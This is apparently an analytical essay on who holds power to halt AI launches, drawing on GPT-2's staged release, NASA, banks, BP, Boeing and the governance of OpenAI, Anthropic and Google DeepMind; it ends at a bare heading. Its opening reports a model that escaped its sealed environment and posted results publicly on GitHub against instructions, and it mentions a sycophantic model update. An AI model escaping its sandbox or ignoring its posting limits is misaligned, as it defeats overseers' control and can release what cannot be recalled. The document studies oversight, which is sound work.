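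OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer case. Employees were trying out a model that could work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one exercise, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sealed environment and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored access for a limited number of employees.

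OpenAI counts this as a success for iterative deployment, and it did find the problems before any customer had the model. It closed the GitHub post quickly, but others had already copied the method, and six later record-breaking entries in a public competition cite it. The post only described a faster way to train a small language model. If it had contained instructions for a weapon, OpenAI couldn't have taken those back either.

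A developer can lose control of a gradual release in the same way. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model itself leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, raised another difficulty in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from the previous ones. The company would then learn less from the last model about the next one.

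OpenAI concedes that a model's risks may someday outweigh its benefits, and says it might then test the model in a controlled setting or limit it to trusted users. The argument for learning from use therefore doesn't establish how many users a company needs. A safety team can fully accept this argument and still ask for a thousand testers before a release to a hundred million customers.

### GPT-2, a disputed false alarm

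OpenAI now presents its staged release of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". GPT-2 was a language model that could often write a coherent page of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam. In February 2019 the company published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the rest. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

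This case is mainly evidence of how well careful people can predict harm. It was not a dispute between a safety team and a product team, since OpenAI was not yet selling its models.

During the nine months, OpenAI and four outside research groups studied what the model could do. OpenAI reported in November that people surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found people discussing misuse on public forums but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. Skilled groups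 such as government agencies were much harder to monitor.

The delay could have prevented some misuse, but it can't explain why so little appeared after anyone could download the full model. By August 2019 OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, reconsidered the decision to withhold the model in *Import AI 375* (2024). He concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly years later and with much better models, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he expected. He regretted that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to support its warnings. He suspected that withholding the model had encouraged others to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough estimate, training such a model had become at least a hundred times cheaper in five years,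 so nobody could have kept it scarce for long.

Miles Brundage, who also worked on the release, denies that OpenAI was too cautious. He wrote on X that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, an approach it now calls iterative deployment. He was more worried that OpenAI was drawing the lesson that staff need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to stop a launch and should otherwise "just keep shipping". That is nearly the opposite of Saunders's rule. Neither rule would suit the company with 100 launches, which does best by acting on warnings that are right one time in six.

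In 2019, Hugh Zhang raised a different objection in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, arguing that technologies that deceive people lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. He thought Photoshop did little damage to society because people learned to distrust photographs. Zelikman replied that people rely far more on writing than on pictures to communicate. Readers who know about fake comments still can't tell which ones are fake, so a flood of them could create a false impression of public support. But he also expected copies of GPT-2 within months, and he valued the episode partly as practice on a low-stakes case.

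The warning about GPT-2 was wrong about how soon the harm would come and how serious it would be. But the delay seems to have done fairly little harm, because developers could build writing and programming tools with the smaller versions while they waited. The warning looks like one of the 19 false alarms in the example, and one false alarm is a weak reason to ignore the other 22 warnings.

OpenAI and its former staff may have lost some credibility as a result, though. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, it had the kind of evidence that Clark wished OpenAI had collected. In one test, the model produced 181 working attacks on flaws in Firefox, compared with two by its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public in June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

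The psychologist Gary Marcus saw the same trick in both cases and called it "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. A release after two months doesn't prove the warning was false, because Anthropic had added safeguards and given defenders a head start. But Marcus has a point about incentives, because a company can attract customers and investors by calling its own model dangerous. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask for the evidence.

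### Who decides what counts as harm?

Some disputes continue after everyone agrees on the facts. In March 2025 Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why the company was relaxing its rules on generating images. She wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. OpenAI would stop refusing whole categories of sensitive requests and concentrate on preventing real-world harm, which she presented as humility about how much the company didn't know. A month later, a team that worked on model behaviour objected to the flattering GPT-4o update.

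Sam Altman made a similar argument that October, after critics attacked OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotica. He said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. According to 404 Media, he compared the plan to the age limits society sets for films.

Safety staff know more than most people about how a model fails, but they have no special insight into whether adults should read erotica. A small group with similar views could easily mistake its own taste for a safety standard. But nobody elected the product managers or the chief executive either, and they also decide a moral question for other people when they launch a product. Altman's argument works best when the user is the main person affected. It does not justify letting strangers undress someone in a photograph,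 as Grok did, because the person in the photograph never agreed to it.

OpenAI later shelved the erotica plan indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’*. Those investors had no better claim to speak for the public than the safety staff did.

### Bad objections and bad procedures

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI handled GPT-2 but did not decide whether the company was right to withhold it. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before academics could study it, published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and made the decision alone. EFF wanted OpenAI to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts first.

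*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access. Zhang suggested that a developer who wanted a delay should commit to a release date, so that a temporary precaution would not become permanent.

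A manager can also be right to reject a weak objection but reach the decision badly, for instance by considering only the company's losses or by deciding while a personal bonus depends on the launch date. A good result doesn't excuse this, since 95 of the 100 launches in the example would go well whoever decided. Saunders warns that people who have spent a long time building a system and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. That is a reason to have someone outside the product team, and sometimes outside the safety team as well, judge the risks.

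For each warning, the company could record how much harm the safety team expects and how much the product team thinks a delay would hurt the company and its users. After enough launches, it could estimate whether the safety team is right one time in six or one time in twenty. It would learn mostly from the warnings it overruled, because once engineers fix a product, the company can't observe what the original version would have done.

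## What happened in other industries when safety staff gained power?

An AI company that began keeping such records today would need years to learn much from them. Space agencies, banks, oil companies and aircraft makers have argued about safety and schedules for decades. After disasters, several of them gave safety staff more independence or authority.

### Challenger and the habit of accepting damage

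On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints in each booster, and they wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers attacked their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

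The engineers had better evidence than they presented. They had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and since one of those had launched at 75°F, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. A safety specialist might have asked for that comparison, but nobody had invited one to the call.

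In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly broken the rules, contrary to the popular story. Engineers first found a damaged seal in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. Each time they found damage, they looked for its cause, concluded that enough safety margin remained, and approved the next flight. Slightly worse damage then looked normal by comparison, a process Vaughan called the "normalisation of deviance". For most of those years nobody had to override the engineers, because they agreed that the risk was acceptable.

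The power to stop a launch does little good if the person who holds it has come to see the fault as normal. AI companies could also come to accept faults if they judge a new model mainly against the one it replaces, as OpenAI seems to have judged GPT-6.1 Sol. A fault that causes no disaster in one release can then become the standard for the next.

### An authority with no deadline to meet

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit but didn't get them. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required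 proof that it was safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers who relied on layers of cumbersome rules. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system of 1986, which had lacked staff, independence and authority. The shuttle programme also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to keep it in check. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

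The board recommended an independent technical authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, this body would write the technical standards, and nobody else could grant a waiver from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme, according to Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*

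The power to decide what counts as an anomaly directly addressed the problem Vaughan had described, because the shuttle programme could no longer declare damage normal by itself. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA gave the new role to its chief engineer. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. Discovery launched in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam, so NASA stopped flights for a redesign. In June 2006, at the formal review before the next launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety declared "no-go" because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery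 returned safely.

The reform still allowed overrides, but it changed how this one happened. The objectors spoke directly to the person who would decide, and Griffin explained his reasons in public. When Google launched Bard, by contrast, the reviewers' advice to stop may never have reached the senior leaders.

The shuttles flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without losing a crew. NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. The agency had also flown 87 successful missions between the two accidents. So the accident record can't show whether the technical authority made the shuttle safer.

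An AI company could copy the separate funding and the freedom from deadlines fairly easily. But control over waivers is useful only if there are detailed standards to waive. NASA had built up a great many over decades of work on rockets and aircraft, while AI developers have agreed on thresholds for only a few severe risks.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks provide better statistics, because there are many of them and the stock market prices their risks daily. Their traders can earn large bonuses by taking risks that pay off in most years and occasionally ruin the bank. A chief risk officer who tries to restrain them is in much the same position as the head of a safety team.

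Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They went through the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 and built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combines six items:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
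- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The index includes the risk officer's pay as a sign of power because outsiders can't observe who wins arguments inside a bank. By this measure, few banks had a powerful risk officer. Some form of chief risk officer appears in 81% of the yearly records, but one was among the five best-paid executives in only 21%.

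The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This loss averaged 4.7%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next year.

An earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), used a slightly different sample of 74 banks from 2000 to 2008 and measured tail risk on the market's worst days instead of each bank's. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. If tail risk follows a bell curve, a fall that large would give an average bank less tail risk than about 73% of banks.

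### Do cautious banks just hire stronger risk officers?

These results would look similar if risk officers achieved nothing and cautious banks gave theirs more power. In an invented example where risk officers have no effect, ten cautious banks lose 3% on a bad day and ten bold ones lose 6%. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the bold ones have a powerful risk officer. Banks with powerful officers then lose (8 × 3% + 2 × 6%) / 10 = 3.6% on average, a third less than the 5.4% the others lose.

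Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks after the 1998 Russian financial crisis suggests that a bank's lasting culture shapes both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk officer. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade. Their risk management also didn't improve any faster, as would be expected if they had learned from heavy losses.

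To deal with this, the researchers also compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out a bank's permanent caution as the explanation but not a change in its caution. Bushman, Dey and Smith (2017) found that the same index fell after a chief executive they classed as materialistic replaced one who was not. If a new chief executive weakens the risk officer and tells the traders to take more risk, the officer's power will fall as the bank's risk rises, even if neither causes the other. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that this probably happens, but their further tests suggest that it doesn't explain the whole effect.

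The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner test by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law, but neither the committee nor the officer had a clear effect of its own. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk.

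Both findings could be correct. The law made banks create a post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the person in that post had. Some banks may have treated the new post as a nuisance and given the officer no real influence. The data also end in 2015, the year of the final deadline, so banks that complied late had little time to change.

A risk officer might also do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy new, untested derivatives. Many took the job aiming to get the most profit for a given amount of risk. Pernell told the University of Toronto that their appointment also signalled to other managers that somebody else was handling risk. Those managers may therefore have become less careful, like the product managers who trusted other teams' checks.

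For AI companies, the banking evidence supports having a senior, well-paid safety chief more than it supports a legal duty to appoint one. It doesn't show that such a person would reduce harm to the public, because tail risk measures losses to a bank's own shareholders, who have good reason to want a strong risk officer. But much of the harm from an AI product would never affect the company's share price.

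### BP moves its safety experts out of the line of command

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that safety suffers when a company leaves it to the managers of each site. His main example is BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The refinery's process safety manager, who dealt with the risk of fires and explosions, had no reporting link to BP's vice-president for health and safety, according to Engineers Ireland. Head office wrote safety standards but had no role in enforcing them.

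BP was still decentralised in 2010, when a blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP's engineers answered to local line managers. If an engineer proposed a safer method, the manager weighed it against production and cost, and no senior technical expert had to consider it first. Hopkins thinks this made good advice too easy to dismiss.

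BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, then set up a Safety and Operational Risk division. Its specialists work inside the operating units, so they see problems early, but they report through their own chain to the top of the company. They also have what BP calls "defined intervention rights", which HSJ described as authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities. They therefore have both the knowledge of an embedded specialist and the independence of a central team, a combination that few of the technology companies in the interview studies achieved.

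Monteiro and Hopkins spent time in 2016 and 2017 at another oil company, which had kept safety decentralised. If one group of safety experts objected to a plan, staff at the company's sites would "shop around" by asking another group, so the experts had to meet informally to keep their answers consistent. The company had centralised its human resources managers, who reported to head office, but each site's safety manager still reported to the head of the site.

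Two production facilities owned by the same company each lost a backup pump from a safety system. One treated this as an increase in risk and paid for a temporary replacement. The other completed the paperwork, decided that the risk had not changed, and kept operating for almost two months. Head office's safety experts had no part in that decision. The regulator discovered the difference during inspections and shut the second facility down until it repaired the pump or properly assessed the risk.

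These cases explain convincingly how a safety expert's place in a company can affect decisions, but they don't measure the effect of moving that expert. Researchers chose BP because it had disasters, and a fair test would also need to include decentralised companies that had none. Accident statistics are also weak evidence about a single company. In a paper for a conference on industrial hazards, Bruyere warns that once injuries are rare, yearly changes are mostly due to chance. A low injury rate may even hide the danger of an explosion, because explosions have different causes from slips and falls.

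### Who uses a right to stop work?

Many oil and construction companies let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous without first asking a manager, a right called stop-work authority. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had this authority, but nobody used it on the night of the blowout. The crew got puzzling results from a pressure test that should have shown whether the well was sealed, convinced themselves there was a harmless explanation, and carried on. American regulators later made stop-work authority compulsory offshore.

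There is little good evidence on how often workers use their right to stop work, and even less on whether accidents fall as a result. Companies seldom publish counts of stoppages, and the counts would be hard to interpret because a site with none may be safe or may have workers who are afraid to stop work.

The Deepwater Horizon crew's experience suggests that workers may not use their right to stop work because they have found an innocent explanation for a warning sign and see no reason to stop. They may also be afraid, since stopping a rig can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and the worker who did it will face the same supervisor the next morning. Toyota has made stopping its assembly lines routine by keeping most stops short and sending a team leader to help whoever pulled the cord. A software engineer could similarly pause a test run for an hour, but delaying the launch of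 a flagship model is more like shutting down a rig.

### Boeing's engineers and the countdown clock

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

Schedule pressure is a main theme of the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus plane, and senior managers put a countdown clock in their conference room. The chief project engineer, who approved the MCAS flight-control software without fully understanding it, received restricted stock options when the plane first flew. Boeing also wanted to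 spare airlines the cost of simulator training, so it avoided design changes that might have led regulators to require that training.

Boeing staff noticed problems before the crashes. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot reacted too slowly to a fault in MCAS and judged that the result would have been "catastrophic". In 2016 engineers asked what would happen if a sensor failed and MCAS kept activating, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged Boeing to halt production temporarily because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but the company didn't even slow it down. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash.

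The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's own staff check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these representatives were supposed to be independent, but the company paid them and decided their careers. In a November 2016 Boeing survey with more than 520 responses, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group said it had happened more than once. The survey measured perceptions and covered more than one aircraft. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns about the MAX inside the company in 2016 but didn't pass them to the FAA.

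The FAA, Boeing's regulator, was not a reliable safeguard either. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over these representatives and penalised companies for interfering with them. A group of experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their management and made interference less likely. But the company could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had left out four bolts. The law had concentrated on how Boeing and the FAA approved designs, but this fault came from the production line.

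Like Boeing's representatives, safety staff at AI companies can hold independent titles and still depend on the company for their pay, promotions and jobs. However, AI companies have no exact equivalent of the representatives' role.

### What carries over to AI companies

In all four industries, companies or agencies had safety staff before things went wrong, but those staff lacked specific powers or protections. NASA's safety staff lacked a budget that the shuttle programme didn't control. BP's engineers needed a senior expert to hear them before a line manager said no, and Boeing's representatives needed protection for their careers. The banking results fit this pattern, since creating a post made no measurable difference, but banks with powerful officers had lower risk. An AI company that creates a safety board or a chief safety officer should therefore expect little from either until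 it has decided who pays these people, who can fire them and who can overrule them.

Better authority also depends on conditions outside the safety team, and AI companies differ from these industries in several of them.

| Field | What everyone agrees is a failure | Outside power to stop work | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | Losing a crew | None, since NASA oversaw itself | 135 flights in 30 years |
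| Banking | Very large losses | Yes, bank supervisors | Traders can change a bank's risks in a day |
| Oil | Explosions, fires and spills | Yes, safety regulators | Plants run for decades |
| Airliners | Crashes | Yes, the FAA and its foreign equivalents | Over five years to develop the 737 MAX |
| Leading AI models | A few severe harms | Limited and new | A new model every few months |

The lack of an agreed measure of failure probably matters most. Nobody at Boeing thought a crash was acceptable, so the argument ended once investigators had found the cause. At Meta, staff and executives disagreed about whether racier chatbots were a fault. A powerful safety officer can settle such a dispute by giving an order, but no accident investigation will show afterwards who was right. These industries' experience applies better to AI that helps with cyberattacks or weapons than to AI that flatters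 users or keeps them company.

Outside regulators helped internal safety staff, although the FAA's record is poor. At the oil company with the missing pump, inspectors found a bad decision that the company's own experts had never seen. In *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*, Hopkins told Kerin (2024) that the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, convinced the British government that it needed a new kind of regulation, which obliged companies to analyse their major hazards carefully. An engineer at such a company can tell a manager that the law requires the analysis. AI safety staff have only recently been able to make this kind of argument.

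AI companies would find these reforms harder to copy because they replace their products quickly. A one-month safety review would have added about 1.5% to the time Boeing spent developing the 737 MAX. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about 11 weeks, so a month is more than a third of the time it was the company's best product. But an AI company usually has an older model that customers can keep using while they wait. It can also withdraw a hosted model within hours, whereas airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for more than four months after the first crash.

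## What would a power to halt launches look like, and has it worked?

A team can have formal authority to halt a launch but little power to do so in practice. NASA's safety officials said "no-go" in 2006, but the head of the agency overruled them and launched. How effective the authority is depends on six choices a company makes when it writes the rule.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
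|---|---|---|
| Who may halt | An adviser to the executive in charge | An officer or committee outside the product side's reporting line |
| What triggers a halt | "Unacceptable risk", left undefined | A test result or missing document named in advance |
| What silence means | The launch goes ahead on its date | The launch waits for a signature |
| Who may override | The executive responsible for the launch, in private | Someone with no stake in the date, who sends written reasons to the board |
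| How long it lasts | A few days, after which it lapses | Until the company meets a stated condition |
| Who controls the holder's pay, budget and dismissal | The chief executive | The board |

A test score fixed in advance can halt a launch without an argument, but it only covers dangers that somebody foresaw. OpenAI had no score for flattery when it released its sycophantic update in 2025. A general right to stop anything too risky would have covered that case, but it would also let a nervous reviewer block products as a matter of taste. A company can combine the two, with automatic stops for harms it can measure and a short discretionary stop for everything else. Some automatic stops don't need anyone to object. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before employees may use models such as GPT-6 Astra.

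What happens when reviewers don't respond matters most when they are overworked. If a launch goes ahead unless someone objects, the team in effect approves every file it doesn't have time to read. If the launch needs a signature, the product team has a reason to supply whatever the reviewers ask for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", so it is more a plan than a rule. Requiring signatures also creates a queue, and reviewers who hold up many harmless launches may start signing without reading.

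Somebody should probably be able to override a halt, since safety staff make mistakes and delays can hurt users. An executive who overrides a halt in good faith can write down the reasons in an hour, which gives the board something to check. A halt also needs a stated condition for ending it. Without one, a product team can wait out a short halt, and a long halt becomes a ban without anyone having to justify it.

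### One launch under two sets of rules

In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with a memory, the safety team finds two weeks before launch that the chatbot stores what users say about their health. Rebuilding the storage would delay the launch and cost $4 million.

Under an advisory review, the team writes a report recommending the delay. A vice-president reads it, compares the $4 million with the share of the harm the company would pay for, and launches on time. The vice-president has broken no rule and did not have to put anything in writing. The team can complain to the chief executive, but the product will be out by the time they meet.

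Under a binding review, the chatbot can't launch without the signature of a safety officer who reports to the board. The officer refuses to sign until the chatbot stops storing health information or someone shows that a leak is much less likely than it looks. The vice-president can meet that condition, offer an easier fix such as switching off its memory in conversations about health, or appeal to the chief executive. The chief executive has three days to decide and must send a board committee written reasons for any override. If nobody acts, the chatbot stays unreleased, and after 30 days the officer must renew the halt or let it lapse.

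The rules may matter even more months earlier, when the product manager could have designed the storage safely for $500,000. If a late halt costs $4 million, the safe design is worth paying for when the manager thinks the chance of a halt is above 12.5%. If executives side with an advisory team 5% of the time, the manager will take the risk. If a binding review would stop half of such launches, the expected loss is $2 million and the manager will fix the storage at the start. But if the chief executive overrides four halts in five, the chance of a lasting halt falls to 10%, and the manager will take the risk again.

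Outsiders who see no halted launches can't tell whether the power to halt them is effective. Product teams may be designing their products to avoid a halt, or the power may be worthless.

### A rule about which goal prevails

Halt authority determines who can stop a launch, while formal priority for safety is a written rule that safety prevails when it conflicts with another goal. Without that rule, a committee that can stop a launch may decide that a large profit justifies a moderate risk. If a company has the rule but no halt authority, the chief executive has to enforce it against his or her own plans.

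In October 2025, OpenAI promised California and Delaware that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The promise was part of its agreements with the two states, whose attorneys general it needed not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Directors of such a corporation normally balance shareholders' returns against its purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

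Taken literally, a rule like this would forbid almost every product, because every chatbot carries some risk and the rule lets no profit outweigh it. The company still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the dispute becomes about that. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at 12 developers and found none that had stated its limit as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

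The rule excludes only financial reasons. An executive can still argue that a delay would hurt patients or give the lead to a careless rival. But the agreements don't allow a director to argue that a delay would cost $4 million, and financial reasons are the ones product teams find easiest to quantify.

### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, so only the board could overrule them. At first, the board's Safety and Security Committee could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that it gained the authority to delay launches in September 2024, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee.

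OpenAI's documents differ on how far this authority goes. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee oversees launches "along with the full board" and can delay a release until the company addresses its concerns. That wording leaves unclear whether the committee can act when the other directors disagree. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, only the board can reverse a decision.

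The October 2025 agreements are clearer. According to Delaware's statement on the deal, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also gave him some distance from the business. He sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, but not on the company's own board. He may still attend the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety.

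The committee's other three members at the time also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then worked on testing AI models for the American government. Like Kolter, he has no vote on the company's board.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever stopped a release. In November 2025 Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. "Request" understates the committee's power to require a delay, though he may just have been speaking loosely.

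OpenAI has since held back several models, but no public account credits the committee. OpenAI's account of the delays to GPT-6 Astra gives the reasons but not who made the decision. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers raised the concerns that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have insisted in private, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

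The committee's role in routine decisions is also vague. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its judgements at each stage of development "may be reviewed with" the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but this wording does not specify how many of those judgements either body sees.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and no published rule covers what happens if they disagree. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge other people's. This matters because someone who has helped approve a plan is badly placed to challenge it. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues can't easily ignore a co-founder, but he also owns part of the company and helps build the models he judges.

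Under the May 2025 version of the policy, which Stelling and colleagues rated, employees could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't halt a launch itself, but it can choose a majority of the directors, who could replace the chief executive.

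Google DeepMind ties its rules to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one of these levels can't go on general release until a governance body judges its safety case adequate, so the default is no release. But the framework doesn't name the body. Stelling and colleagues found a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework, but could not tell whether those bodies advise or oversee. Outsiders don't know who would decide to block a release, or who could overrule that decision.

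Google DeepMind's rules are looser for models that might act against their developer's wishes. The company called its levels for this risk exploratory and set no explicit standard for accepting it. There is no public record of Anthropic's officer or a Google DeepMind governance body stopping a release that other executives wanted.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do it, and no shareholder could vote them out.

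But Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had power too. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered that deal. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

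The directors were not trying to stop a product, so the episode did not directly test a power to halt launches. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was one of the subjects on which trust broke down. The directors gave employees a vague statement with no examples, and most employees sided with Altman.

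A halt binds a chief executive only if somebody can punish them for ignoring it. OpenAI's directors used the heaviest punishment, dismissal, and couldn't make it last. A committee with a smaller power, such as delaying one model by a month, asks much less of employees and investors, so it might succeed where the board failed. It would have a better chance if it could publish its reasons the same day.

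### A test in India that skipped the review

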